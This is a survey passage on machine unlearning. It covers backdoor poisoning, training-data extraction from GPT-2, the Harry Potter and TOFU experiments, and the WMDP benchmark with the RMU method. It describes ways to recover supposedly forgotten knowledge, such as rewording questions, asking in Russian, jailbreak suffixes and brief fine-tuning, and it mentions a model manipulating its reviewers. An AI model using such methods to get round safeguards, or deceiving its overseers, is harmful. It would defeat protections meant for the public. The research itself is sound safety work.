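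The same problems appeared in a language model. Hayes and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary questions and answers, plus 300 items they planned to remove: random strings, invented private details and false answers. They tried two removal methods, training the model further on the retained data and training it to make the unwanted answers less likely. With the first method, the attack's accuracy never fell below 80% for the private details or the false answers.

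The random strings were hardest to detect after two rounds of unlearning. By the tenth round, the attack worked as well as it had at the start, because the model had changed so much that the strings stood out. Hayes and colleagues then tried to stop unlearning each string at the right moment, which they judged by comparison with models that had never seen it. The attack was still more than 75% accurate, because unlearning the remaining strings kept affecting the ones they had already stopped unlearning.

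Their attacker knows how the developer trained the model and has similar data. They admitted that this is unrealistic in most settings, but defended the choice because the creators of unlearning methods rarely say which attackers they have in mind. The common test ranked the methods in a similar order, so researchers can still use it for rough comparisons, but they can't use it to measure how well a method protects someone who has asked for deletion.

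### Removing poisoned data

One of Cao and Yang's main reasons for proposing machine unlearning in 2015 was to repair models after an attack. Poisoned data are also a good test of unlearning, because their effects are easier to see than those of an ordinary record. For example, an attacker might add photographs of stop signs with a small yellow sticker to the training data and label them as speed-limit signs. The network then learns to misread any stop sign with the sticker, a hidden fault called a backdoor. If it still misreads these signs after unlearning the photographs, the method has failed.

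Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested whether several practical unlearning methods for large networks could remove the effects of poisoned training data. They reported that methods that had done well against membership inference failed to remove these effects. A method can apparently hide the fact that a network was trained on certain examples without removing what the network learned from them.

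This is a much worse result than Cao and Yang got with their malware detector, which recovered completely. Pawelczyk and colleagues saw some signs that unlearning could help remove poison efficiently, but concluded that the methods were not "ready for prime time" and did not yet offer much benefit over retraining.

*MUBox* (2025), a framework for comparing unlearning methods, found more varied results. In one test, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had to unlearn poisoned images, which had false labels. A method that pushes many weights towards zero gave the best balance between removing the poison and keeping the network accurate. Another method, PGU, could not maintain accuracy when the number of poisoned images rose from 2,500 to 5,000. Results against backdoors also depended heavily on the type of attack, so success against one kind of poison is weak evidence that a method will work against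 another.

The *MUBox* tests all assumed that the developer had already found all the poisoned data. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) considered the more likely case in which the developer has found only some of it. Even retraining without the known examples then fails, because the new network learns the same fault from the remaining poison. A method that perfectly imitated retraining would fail too. The developer needs a method that uses the known examples to remove the whole fault, including what the network learned from the undiscovered poison.

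Schoepf and Foster adapted the unlearning method SSD for this purpose. Their version removed poison more effectively and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. KARMA, the earlier program for repairing spam filters, had approached the same problem by searching for the rest of the poisoned data.

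## From deleting records to deleting knowledge in language models

Developers who want a large language model to forget something usually cannot find all the training data that taught it, like developers who have found only part of the poisoned data. These models learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, and thousands of documents may contain the same fact. For example, a model can learn from reviews, encyclopaedia articles and fan fiction that Harry Potter's best friends are Ron and Hermione, so retraining it without the novels would probably not remove this fact.

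Retraining also came to require too much computation to be a practical way of checking whether unlearning had worked. Llama 2 7B, a fairly small language model that Meta released in 2023, took over 184,000 hours of processor time to train. The organisers of the 2023 unlearning competition compared each entry with 512 retrained networks, and retraining Llama 2 7B that many times would take about 94 million hours. Researchers needed other ways to decide what a language model should forget and whether it had done so.

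### Recovering training text word for word

The first worry was that language models would repeat private text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had memorised some passages exactly. Many people had thought large models were unlikely to repeat private text, because they trained on so much text that they did almost as well on new documents as on those they had trained on. GPT-2's average loss was only about 10% lower on its training data, but this average hid the individual passages it had memorised.

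Their attack needed only the model's outputs and the probabilities it gave to text:

1. They generated a large number of passages from GPT-2 in three ways, one of which started the model off with snippets from the web.
2. They ranked the passages by six measures of memorisation. One compared the probability GPT-2 gave to a passage with how far ordinary compression software could shrink it. Compression works well on repetitive text, so a passage that is hard to compress but highly probable to the model is suspicious.
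3. They took 100 high-ranking passages from each of the 18 combinations, searched for them on the web, and had GPT-2's creators check them against the training data.

Of the 1,800 candidates, 604 contained memorised text. For the best combination of methods, the share was 67%. Sixteen passages included the contact details of private individuals. GPT-2 had also memorised a random string of 87 characters that appeared in only one training document, though ten times within it. Some of the recovered text was no longer on the web pages it came from, so something a person had persuaded a website to delete might still be in the model.

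Larger models memorised more. One training document listed certain web addresses many times, and the largest version of GPT-2 could reproduce every address that occurred at least 33 times. The smallest version reproduced none of them without extra help.

Carlini and colleagues verifiably recovered about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data, according to *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). Attackers who already have part of a document can recover much more. *SoK* (2023) cites later work by Carlini and others showing that another model, GPT-J, had memorised at least 1% of its training data.

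Chatbots recite memorised text less readily, but they haven't necessarily memorised less. *Verbatim Recall In LLMs* (Tishler, 2026) describes an experiment on 81 copyrighted books in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full passages. Before fine-tuning, the models reproduced almost none of the books' text from such summaries. Afterwards, they reproduced up to 85–90% of a book left out of the fine-tuning. GPT-4o reproduced text by dozens of unrelated authors after being fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels.

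### Raising the loss on chosen sequences

Memorised text at least gives the developer something definite to remove. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, proposed doing so by running training backwards. The loss on a sequence of tokens x₁, …, x_T is

L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where θ stands for the model's weights and p is the probability it gives to each token after reading the ones before. Ordinary training lowers this loss by moving the weights against its gradient. Jang and colleagues moved them the other way:

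θ ← θ + η∇L(θ),

where η sets the size of the step. This is gradient ascent, and it makes the chosen text less likely each time.

They used two scores to decide when to stop. Memorisation accuracy is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when given the true text before each one. Extraction likelihood measures how much of the rest of the sequence the model reproduces, in runs of ten tokens, when it continues from different points in the sequence. They counted a sequence as forgotten once both scores were no higher than the model's averages for text it had never trained on.

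This threshold doesn't show how well a model retrained without that particular text would predict it. A model that had never seen a common software licence might predict much of it from similar licences, so meeting the threshold could require too much forgetting. It could also require too little, since a letter may count as forgotten if the model gets most of it wrong but still predicts the sender's phone number.

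Jang and colleagues tested the method on three sizes of GPT-Neo, an open language model. They tried to make each model forget 32 sequences of 200 tokens at once. The table gives percentages before and after unlearning.

| Parameters | Memorisation accuracy | Average on nine tests of ability | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 77.4 → 27.4 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 92.2 → 30.4 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 |
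| 2.7 billion | 93.4 → 31.0 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 |

The largest model lost little performance, and unlearning took about 3.5 million times less computation than retraining. But forgetting 128 sequences at once made models of every size substantially worse. Forgetting them in four successive groups of 32 avoided almost all of this damage.

Gradient ascent can wreck a model because it speeds up as the text becomes less likely. The push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If p is 99%, the push is 0.01, so forgetting starts slowly. Once p has fallen to 1%, the push is 0.99. Ordinary training, by contrast, slows down as the model's predictions improve. The loss also has no maximum, since halving the probability always adds 0.69 to it. The weights therefore keep changing until the developer stops the program, even if the text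 is already far less likely than it would be to a model that had never seen it.

Damage from unlearning spreads because the same weights produce all the model's text. After unlearning a page of publishers' addresses, GPT-Neo no longer recited it but produced nonsense such as "Level two is levels one and two together". A model that had never seen the page would more likely have made up some addresses. Nonsense on one subject can reveal what a developer tried to remove, much like the Streisand effect in image classifiers.

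### Teaching a model not to know Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter novels from Llama 2 7B. The two Microsoft researchers were motivated partly by copyright lawsuits against AI companies. They considered gradient ascent but found it unpromising. If a character in the novels says "Hello. My name is Harry", lowering the probability of "Harry" mostly teaches the model that names don't follow "my name is". In a sentence about Harry's two best friends, lowering the probability of "Ron" would leave "Hermione" as the most likely answer.

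In "Who's Harry Potter?" (2023), Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich wanted to replace each of a language model's predictions with the one it would make if it had never been trained on the Harry Potter books. They couldn't train such a model, so they estimated its predictions by combining two methods.

For the first, they trained the model further on the books to make a "reinforced" version even more inclined to mention Harry Potter. Any token whose score rises in this version is probably specific to the books. If v stands for the scores a model gives to all possible next tokens, the estimate is

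v_generic = v_baseline − α × max(0, v_reinforced − v_baseline),

with α set to 5. Suppose the original model gives "Ron" a score of 12 and "her" a score of 10, and the reinforced model gives them 13 and 9.5. The generic score for "Ron" is 12 − 5 × 1 = 7, while "her" stays at 10 and becomes the preferred word. The formula works badly when the original model is already so sure of "Ron" that further training barely raises its score.

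The other method replaced names with ordinary ones. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, went through passages from the books and suggested substitutes for about 1,500 expressions, such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts, "Skyball" for Quidditch and "Jon" for Harry. When the original model reads a passage with these substitutes, its predictions depend less on the books. The full procedure was as follows:

1. Translate a block of the text with the substitutes and record the original model's scores for each next token.
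2. Run the reinforced model on the untranslated block, and use the formula to lower the score of any token that it favours more.
3. Take the highest-scoring token at each position as the new target.
4. Fine-tune the original model to predict these targets when it reads the untranslated text.

The last step trains the model to continue text containing "Harry Potter" as if the name were "Jon". Substitution alone would also have taught it to produce sentences such as "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Jon'". Eldan and Russinovich prevented this by excluding repeated names from the training loss and making their substitutes less likely.

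They said the fine-tuning took about one hour of processor time, but they also gave a figure of half an hour on four processors, which amounts to two hours. The original training took 184,000 hours. They measured familiarity with 300 prompts about the books, scoring answers higher if they revealed names or details unique to the series. The score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. When asked who Harry Potter was, the model now described him as "a British actor, writer, and director". On seven standard tests of general ability, it lost at most 2.6 percentage points.

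The model still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools and could still give the insulting word for wizards of non-magical parentage. Eldan and Russinovich attributed these leaks to material outside the books, such as merchandise, that their unlearning data had not covered. They thought the method might work better on novels full of invented names than on non-fiction, whose ideas have no such names. They acknowledged that more hostile questioning might find knowledge their prompts had missed, and published the model so that others could look for it.

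Researchers soon found that a model fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter could still produce information about the books. The subtitle of *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) describes removing Harry Potter as "harder than reported". *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that asking in Russian was enough to recover some of this information. The model answered that Harry was a character in novels by J. K. Rowling and that Snape taught at a school of magic. An odd string of words in a prompt also made it produce a quotation from Dumbledore. The fine-tuning had used English text, and it had apparently changed the model's responses to English names more than its knowledge of the story.

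A simpler experiment showed that a model could pass the original test without losing any knowledge. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) tried prompts and filters on the same task. Given a sentence about Hermione's time-travel device, Llama 2, with its weights unchanged, replied that it had never heard of the device. The paper lists this as a success, although the model still had all its knowledge of the Harry Potter books.

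Researchers were using a similar idea to remove artists' styles, nudity and other concepts from image generators. These models start from random noise and repeatedly subtract what they predict to be noise, with a text prompt steering each prediction. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Rohit Gandikota and colleagues measured how words such as "Van Gogh" shifted the prediction, then fine-tuned the model to shift it the opposite way. The method closely resembles the formula for generic scores, and it needed only the concept's name, not a set of pictures to forget. Later that year, Minh Pham and colleagues tested seven methods of concept removal in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*. Without changing the weights further, they searched for new inputs to use in place of ordinary words. These inputs made the models draw the supposedly erased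 concepts, whichever of the seven methods had been used.

### Invented authors and a retrained model

Without a version of Llama 2 trained without any Harry Potter text, researchers could not say exactly how the unlearned model should behave. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) solved this problem by using invented knowledge. Its Task of Fictitious Unlearning covers 200 fictitious authors, each with 20 questions and answers on topics such as their birthplace, parents and books. A model can learn about these authors only from this dataset, so the forget set is certain to contain everything it learned about the ones it must forget.

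GPT-4 wrote the biographies. Without detailed instructions, it gave most authors a birth year in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words such as "echoes" and "whispers". Maini and colleagues therefore specified details such as birthplace and genre in advance, so that GPT-4's usual choices would not make the answers easy to guess.

Researchers using TOFU fine-tune one model on all 200 authors and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. They also fine-tune a second copy on only the remaining authors, which provides the retrained reference that *Who's Harry Potter?* lacked. This takes little computation because both copies start from the same general model.

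Forget quality compares the two models by a quantity called the truth ratio. For each question q, it is

R = average of P(wrong answer | q)^(1/length) / P(reworded correct answer | q)^(1/length).

The ratio divides the average score of five similarly worded wrong answers by the score of a reworded correct answer. The exponents keep long answers from scoring lower just because of their length. Maini and colleagues reworded the correct answer because a model may have memorised the original phrasing. If a model gives the wrong answers an average of 0.1 and the right one 0.5, the ratio is 0.2. A model that cannot distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones should have a ratio closer to 1.

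The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test takes these ratios for every question in the forget set, from both models, and finds the cut-off at which their distributions differ most. Suppose 24 of the unlearned model's 40 ratios are below 0.5, compared with 10 of the reference model's 40. The gap is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. If no other cut-off gives a larger gap, the test uses 0.35 to calculate the probability of a gap at least this large between two samples from the same distribution, which here is between 0.01 and 0.02. This probability, or p-value, is the forget quality. A value near 1 means the test found no sign of a difference.

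A test can fail to find a difference because it has too little data. The task with two forgotten authors has only 40 questions, so the gap must exceed about 0.30 before the p-value falls below 0.05. With 20 authors and 400 questions, a gap of about 0.10 is enough. The same high forget quality is therefore weaker evidence of forgetting on the smallest task than on the largest.

TOFU also measures what the model has kept. It takes the harmonic mean of nine scores covering real authors, general facts and the remaining invented authors. This mean falls sharply if any one score is low. With eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01, the ordinary average would be 0.80, but the harmonic mean is 0.08.

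Maini and colleagues tried gradient ascent, two variants that also trained on retained data, and a method that taught the model to say it didn't know. When the model had to forget two authors, no method reached a forget quality of 0.05. When it had to forget more, some methods scored well on forgetting but made the model unusable. After unlearning, a Llama 2 model asked about one author's future plans wrote of a series "behind running running running". The methods seemed to do more damage to knowledge closer to the target. Performance fell first on the other invented authors, then on real authors, and it fell least on general facts.

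Scores improved quickly. By June 2024, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 for forgetting two authors. On the larger tasks, its method produced answers closest in wording to those of a retrained model, while most rival methods removed too much and produced nonsense. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) attributed the decline in ability on TOFU to gradient ascent and largely avoided that decline by using a different loss function. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) called TOFU the field's "de facto testbed".

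This success came on an unusually simple version of the problem, because the developer knows every record that taught the model about an author, and the model learned from those records in a brief fine-tuning at the end. Maini and colleagues compared their authors to a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article, and said finding the right data to forget was a major challenge that TOFU left out.

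### A definition without a forget set

In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), Sijia Liu and colleagues extended unlearning to cover knowledge as well as records, for cases where there is no list of records to delete. They defined the task as removing the influence of unwanted data, and the abilities that come from it, while leaving unrelated knowledge intact. They argued that researchers had neglected the scope of unlearning, meaning which questions a removal should and shouldn't affect.

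Most methods already had a form that suited this definition. As Xu and colleagues write it, leaving out an optional penalty for moving too far from the original weights, they minimise

λ_f × L_f + λ_r × L_r,

where L_f is low when the model has forgotten the target, L_r is low when it does well on what it should keep, and the λs set their relative importance. Gradient ascent with extra training on retained data is one example. Nothing in the formula requires L_f to come from actual training records, so a developer can write examples of the target herself.

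A researcher who wants to delete knowledge from a language model has to choose examples of that knowledge, and she can no longer use a retrained model as an independent standard. If she tests only with English questions in a few standard forms, the model can score well by changing its answers to those questions. Whether the model appears to have forgotten then depends on how hard someone tries to extract the answer.

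### Getting forgotten answers back

*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that unlearning works by shifting a model's focus away from certain key words in a question, which would explain why answers return. Emphasising those words in the prompt restored many answers without changing the model, and recovered about twice as much as repeated random sampling. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, object that existing benchmarks don't include attempts to force answers out or tests of harmless questions close to the target. They extended WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, to include both.

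Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft ran such a test on TOFU. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, on all 200 TOFU authors and applied six unlearning methods to it. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) published the details in August in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, and Microsoft Research presented the results on 30 November in a blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*

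Two of the methods changed only the model's input. Their own creators' measures made them look fairly effective, but with 20 authors to forget, their forget quality was below 0.01. The other four changed the model:

- NPO makes the forgotten answers less likely than they were in the original model. It is more stable than gradient ascent because its push weakens as they become unlikely.
- SimNPO is a simpler version of NPO.
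- AltPO also trains the model to prefer plausible alternative answers, much as Eldan and Russinovich did.
- RMU disrupts the network's internal representation of the forgotten text.

Gupta and colleagues attacked these four after each had unlearned two authors. A second language model rewrote the 40 questions in eight styles, such as role play, false claims of authority and multiple choice, retrying when an attempt failed. A third model scored each answer from 0 to 1 on how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery. Before unlearning, the recovery rate was 87.5%.

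| Method | Forget quality | Recovered, all styles | Recovered, claims of authority | Recovered, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 82.5% | 47.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 82.5% | 50.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 90.0% | 45.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 87.5% | 70.0% |

The method with nearly perfect forget quality still left about three-quarters of the answers recoverable by this measure. Clever wording can't fully explain this, because the most direct style of question also had a recovery rate of around 80%. Forget quality is calculated from the probabilities of prepared answers, not from what the model writes, so the two measures could disagree even without an attack.

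However, the recovery rates probably overstate how much the models remembered. In one example, SimNPO's model stated that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which anyone might guess from his name. A person who checked ten answers without seeing their scores agreed with the automatic scoring on seven. In two of the other three cases, the scoring model had counted a plausible but wrong answer as a recovery.

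The low threshold makes this worse because the scores closely tracked ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording an answer shares with the correct one, and an answer can score well above zero just by repeating the question. Maini and colleagues had found that Llama 2 scored 0.36 on ROUGE-L before it learned anything about the invented authors, and 0.98 afterwards. Some of the answers above 0.2 may therefore be no better than those of a model that had never trained on the two authors. The 87.5% gives an upper point of comparison, but the rate for such a model, which takes little compute to produce with TOFU, would show how much of the remaining 72.8% to 84.3% came from memory.

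Plain questions in seven other languages recovered only 2.95% of the answers, unlike the Russian questions about Harry Potter. That figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because it comes from counting shared words with a threshold of 0.3. The training data also differed, since Llama 2 was probably trained on text about Harry Potter in many languages, while Llama 3.2 was trained on text about the invented authors only in English.

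Tests that measure probabilities instead of written answers avoid some of these scoring problems. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that researchers at Anthropic examined 23 models that had supposedly unlearned cybersecurity. Standard tests suggested that almost all the knowledge was gone, but 14 of the models still gave the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones on most of the questions they could once answer. The researchers partly restored the lost performance by altering a few dozen of about 460,000 artificial neurons, which would be hard to explain if the training had erased the knowledge.

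## Unlearning as a safeguard against hazardous knowledge, 2024 to 2026

From 2024, many researchers studied unlearning as a way to stop people misusing language models. Unlike a hospital that removes a patient's record on the patient's behalf, a developer who removes knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon is trying to restrict some of the model's future users. The forget set may consist of published scientific papers whose authors never asked for deletion. The success of this kind of unlearning depends on how much help a determined user can still get from the model.

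Developers already trained models to refuse dangerous requests, but users could often get past the refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt written for that purpose. Unlearning seemed to offer stronger protection, because a model can't reveal what it doesn't know, whatever the prompt.

### Questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge

Governments and AI companies were testing models for dangerous abilities, but they kept most of the tests private. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, published a test that anyone could use. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each and cost over $200,000 to develop. There are 1,273 questions on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security, according to *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026). (The announcement of the first release, the Center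 for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives a total of 4,157.)

A public benchmark on how to build weapons could help people build them, so Li and colleagues sorted knowledge into three levels. The lowest is general science that a model should keep, such as what mitochondria do in a cell. The highest, which the benchmark leaves out, is information that someone could use directly in an attack. The questions cover the middle level, which is knowledge that leads up to the dangerous kind, closely resembles it or forms part of it. In cybersecurity, for example, they cover each stage of an attack, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine afterwards. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and two more looked for sensitive information in each biology and chemistry question.

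Li and colleagues took a low score to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, because it may know the facts without being able to combine them into a working plan. To check that the public questions were a fair substitute for more sensitive ones, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. A model's accuracy on these was similar to its accuracy on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning.

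### Misdirecting the model's activations

The same paper introduced an unlearning method called RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations for hazardous text at one chosen layer, and to keep its activations for other text unchanged.

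Let M(t) be the activations that the model in training produces for token t at this layer, and M₀(t) those of an unchanged copy. The program first picks a random direction u, a list of numbers with a total length of 1, and keeps it fixed. The loss has two parts:

L_forget = average of ‖M(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens of hazardous text,

L_retain = average of ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖² over the tokens of harmless text,

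and training minimises L_forget + α × L_retain. The bars with the small 2 stand for squared distance, c sets how far from zero the target lies, and α sets the importance of leaving harmless text alone.

Suppose each token has only two activations, u is (0.6, 0.8) and c is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A hazardous token starts at (3, 1), which gives a forget loss of 3² + 7² = 58. A harmless token starts at (2, 2), with a retain loss of 0. If training moves the hazardous token to (5, 7) and the harmless one to (2.1, 2), the forget loss falls to 2 and the retain loss rises to 0.01. With α = 100, the total loss falls from 58 to 2 + 100 × 0.01 = 3.

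Training pushes the activations of every hazardous token towards the same point, whatever the token means, so they carry less information. That point is also far from zero, and Li and colleagues' experiments suggested that later layers have difficulty processing such large activations. The loss has a minimum, unlike the loss in gradient ascent, so the push weakens as training approaches it. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory.

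Li and colleagues used biology papers and material from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as hazardous text, and Wikipedia articles as harmless text. They did not train on the WMDP questions because they wanted a method that could remove a whole subject given only a sample of it. They had also collected harmless texts on biology and computing, but RMU worked better when the harmless text was very different from the hazardous text, since similar text could reteach the model what it had just unlearned. They did not remove chemistry knowledge because they doubted that the benefits would outweigh the damage to general ability.

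The table gives scores before and after unlearning. All are percentages except the last column, which rates the quality of the model's conversation.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) | Conversation (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
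| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

Random guessing would score 25%, so Zephyr's lead over guessing in biology fell by 84%, from 38.7 points to 6.2. SCRUB, the method described earlier for image classifiers, lowered Zephyr's biology score only to 43.8%. It also reduced the model's general knowledge score to 51.2% and its conversation score to 1.43.

The MMLU average understates the damage to subjects close to RMU's targets. RMU greatly lowered scores on the two closest, virology and computer security, but these are only two of MMLU's 57 subjects. If every subject counts equally, losing 30 points in each lowers the average by about one point. Li and colleagues acknowledged that removing knowledge with both good and bad uses could harm defenders as much as attackers. They suggested giving approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, access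 to the original model and everyone else the unlearned one. Later methods still have this problem, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports a clear trade-off on WMDP between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping general ability.

### What a low score can mean

Li and colleagues also looked for knowledge that the unlearned models might still hold. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read the right answers from a model's activations, and it did only slightly better than guessing. They then ran an automated jailbreak, which searches for text to add to a prompt, on only one question from each subject. The original Yi model answered within 50 steps, but the unlearned one was still producing gibberish after 2,500. Li and colleagues conceded that RMU, which changes just three layers, might obscure knowledge more than it removes it.

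Gibberish is an odd response from a model that merely lacks knowledge, and the multiple-choice scores are odd too. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. A model that knew no biology but followed this rule would outscore all three unlearned models in the table. Scores near 30% may therefore mean that RMU disrupts how a model processes such questions, in addition to any effect on its knowledge.

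A method can even produce a low score without changing the model's weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a program that redirects Zephyr's activations while the model runs. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, slightly lower than with RMU, and the MMLU score fell by less than a point. The unaltered weights must still contain all the knowledge.

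The text that WMDP supplies for unlearning also covers only part of what its questions test. *SHRED* (2026) describes a search of this text for words of at least seven characters from each correct answer. The search found a match for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity ones, and many matches were coincidences. It could also have missed real matches for answers made up of short terms. Even so, a model retrained without the supplied text would probably still answer many of the cybersecurity questions correctly. A method that lowers the score to 25% has therefore not imitated retraining without that text, though a developer worried about misuse may want the lower score.

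### Recovery after further training

Li and colleagues did not claim that RMU would withstand further training. A company that keeps its weights private can let customers fine-tune a model and then apply unlearning before they use it, but it can't do this once it publishes the weights, because anyone can train a copy and the company can't recall it.

Later researchers found that further training brought back much of the removed ability. Lee, Foote and colleagues reported in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) that a few steps of fine-tuning could reverse the effects of existing methods. O'Brien and colleagues cited nine papers as evidence that several hundred steps or fewer could consistently undo existing safeguards.

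When a model quickly recovers hazardous knowledge after fine-tuning on hazardous text, it may have kept the knowledge all along or learned it again from the text. An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues helps to separate these explanations. They protected some models with circuit breaking, which scrambles the activations for hazardous text, much as RMU does. When they then trained these models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the protection rapidly stopped working. Other models, whose original training data had contained little hazardous biology, did not improve at the biology questions after training on the same articles. The articles evidently did not teach the answers, so the protected models must have kept much of the knowledge.

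One would expect this from output suppression. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues, who thought in 2023 that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that stay in the model. If the wrapper is all that hides the knowledge, even unrelated training can disturb it.

Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in a seemingly ideal method. They trained a model to imitate one that had never seen the unwanted information, and a little fine-tuning still reversed the unlearning. Two models can therefore give similar answers even when only one has the knowledge. This is a problem for every test that judges unlearning by comparing outputs with those of a retrained model, as TOFU does.

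The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) lists unlearning as a way to remove abilities that could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It also warns that the methods often fail to remove these abilities robustly and may damage knowledge worth keeping. Ideally, unlearning would withstand deliberate extraction, questions in foreign languages and small amounts of fine-tuning.

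### Putting the knowledge back through the prompt

Even if unlearning removed knowledge completely, a user could supply it again in the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) called this "ununlearning" in *UnUnlearning*. It relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to use information in its prompt that was not in its training data.

They illustrate it with a model that knows animals by their features. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. The developer removes the tiger but has to keep "big" and "striped", because the model needs them for the zebra. A user can then explain that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. If M is the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and x a question about tigers,

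M̂(explanation + x) ≈ M(x).

Exact unlearning doesn't help, because a model never trained on tigers can use the explanation just as well. Shumailov and colleagues concluded that developers also need to filter a model's inputs and outputs. They expected the filters to have limits too, because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context.

The argument covers only dangerous content, not privacy. When a company stops using a person's record at her request, it has done what she asked, even if a stranger later types the same facts into a prompt.

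The objection is strongest when a user can find the missing knowledge but can't understand or apply it without help. Someone who already has complete instructions gains little from a model that repeats them. O'Brien and colleagues tested a simple version of the first case with 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers. Their models trained on little hazardous biology did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. But the questions were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract, so the result shows that the models could find an answer in a text and gives little evidence about whether they could help someone carry out a complicated project.

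A model may regain removed knowledge without a user supplying it. Xu and colleagues point out that AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks with other software, can store information in search indexes, caches and long-term memories. These can later return removed knowledge to the model, so testing the model alone can't show that the whole system has lost it.

### Rebuilding an ability from harmless parts

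A model might also recover an ability by reasoning. If it has forgotten that 17 × 23 = 391 but can still multiply, it can work out the answer. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that a model could similarly combine harmless knowledge to rebuild an ability in chemistry or cybersecurity that a developer had removed. They also suggest that removing one way of making a substance could lead a model to a different way of making something harmful.

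They argue that this can happen but don't measure how often. It presumably depends on how well the model reasons, in which case removing facts would give less protection as models improve.

WMDP partly anticipates the objection. Its questions cover components and precursors of dangerous knowledge, so a model that had truly forgotten them would have less material for reconstructing a dangerous ability. But many of these components also have legitimate uses, as the damage to models' knowledge of virology and computer security showed. Removing more of them makes a dangerous ability harder to rebuild, but it also makes the model less useful to people such as medical students.

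Barez and colleagues therefore think unlearning is better suited to privacy, where the target is a specific set of data, than to controlling what a model can do. They see other possible safety uses for it. For example, a developer might remove a model's knowledge of its own training and testing, in case it uses that knowledge to manipulate the people who review it.

### Filtering the text before training

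Developers can also keep hazardous knowledge out of a model by never training it on text that contains that knowledge. Like sharding, this requires them to prepare in advance. To test this approach, O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each model was trained on 500 billion tokens of general text, then another 50 billion in a final stage with more specialised material.

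Their filter worked as follows:

1. A language model listed the key terms in 24,453 biology documents that WMDP supplies for unlearning.
2. A program searched every training document for these terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the general documents passed.
3. The strong filter discarded all the others. A weaker version, which they tried only in the final stage, passed them to a small classifier that they had trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology.

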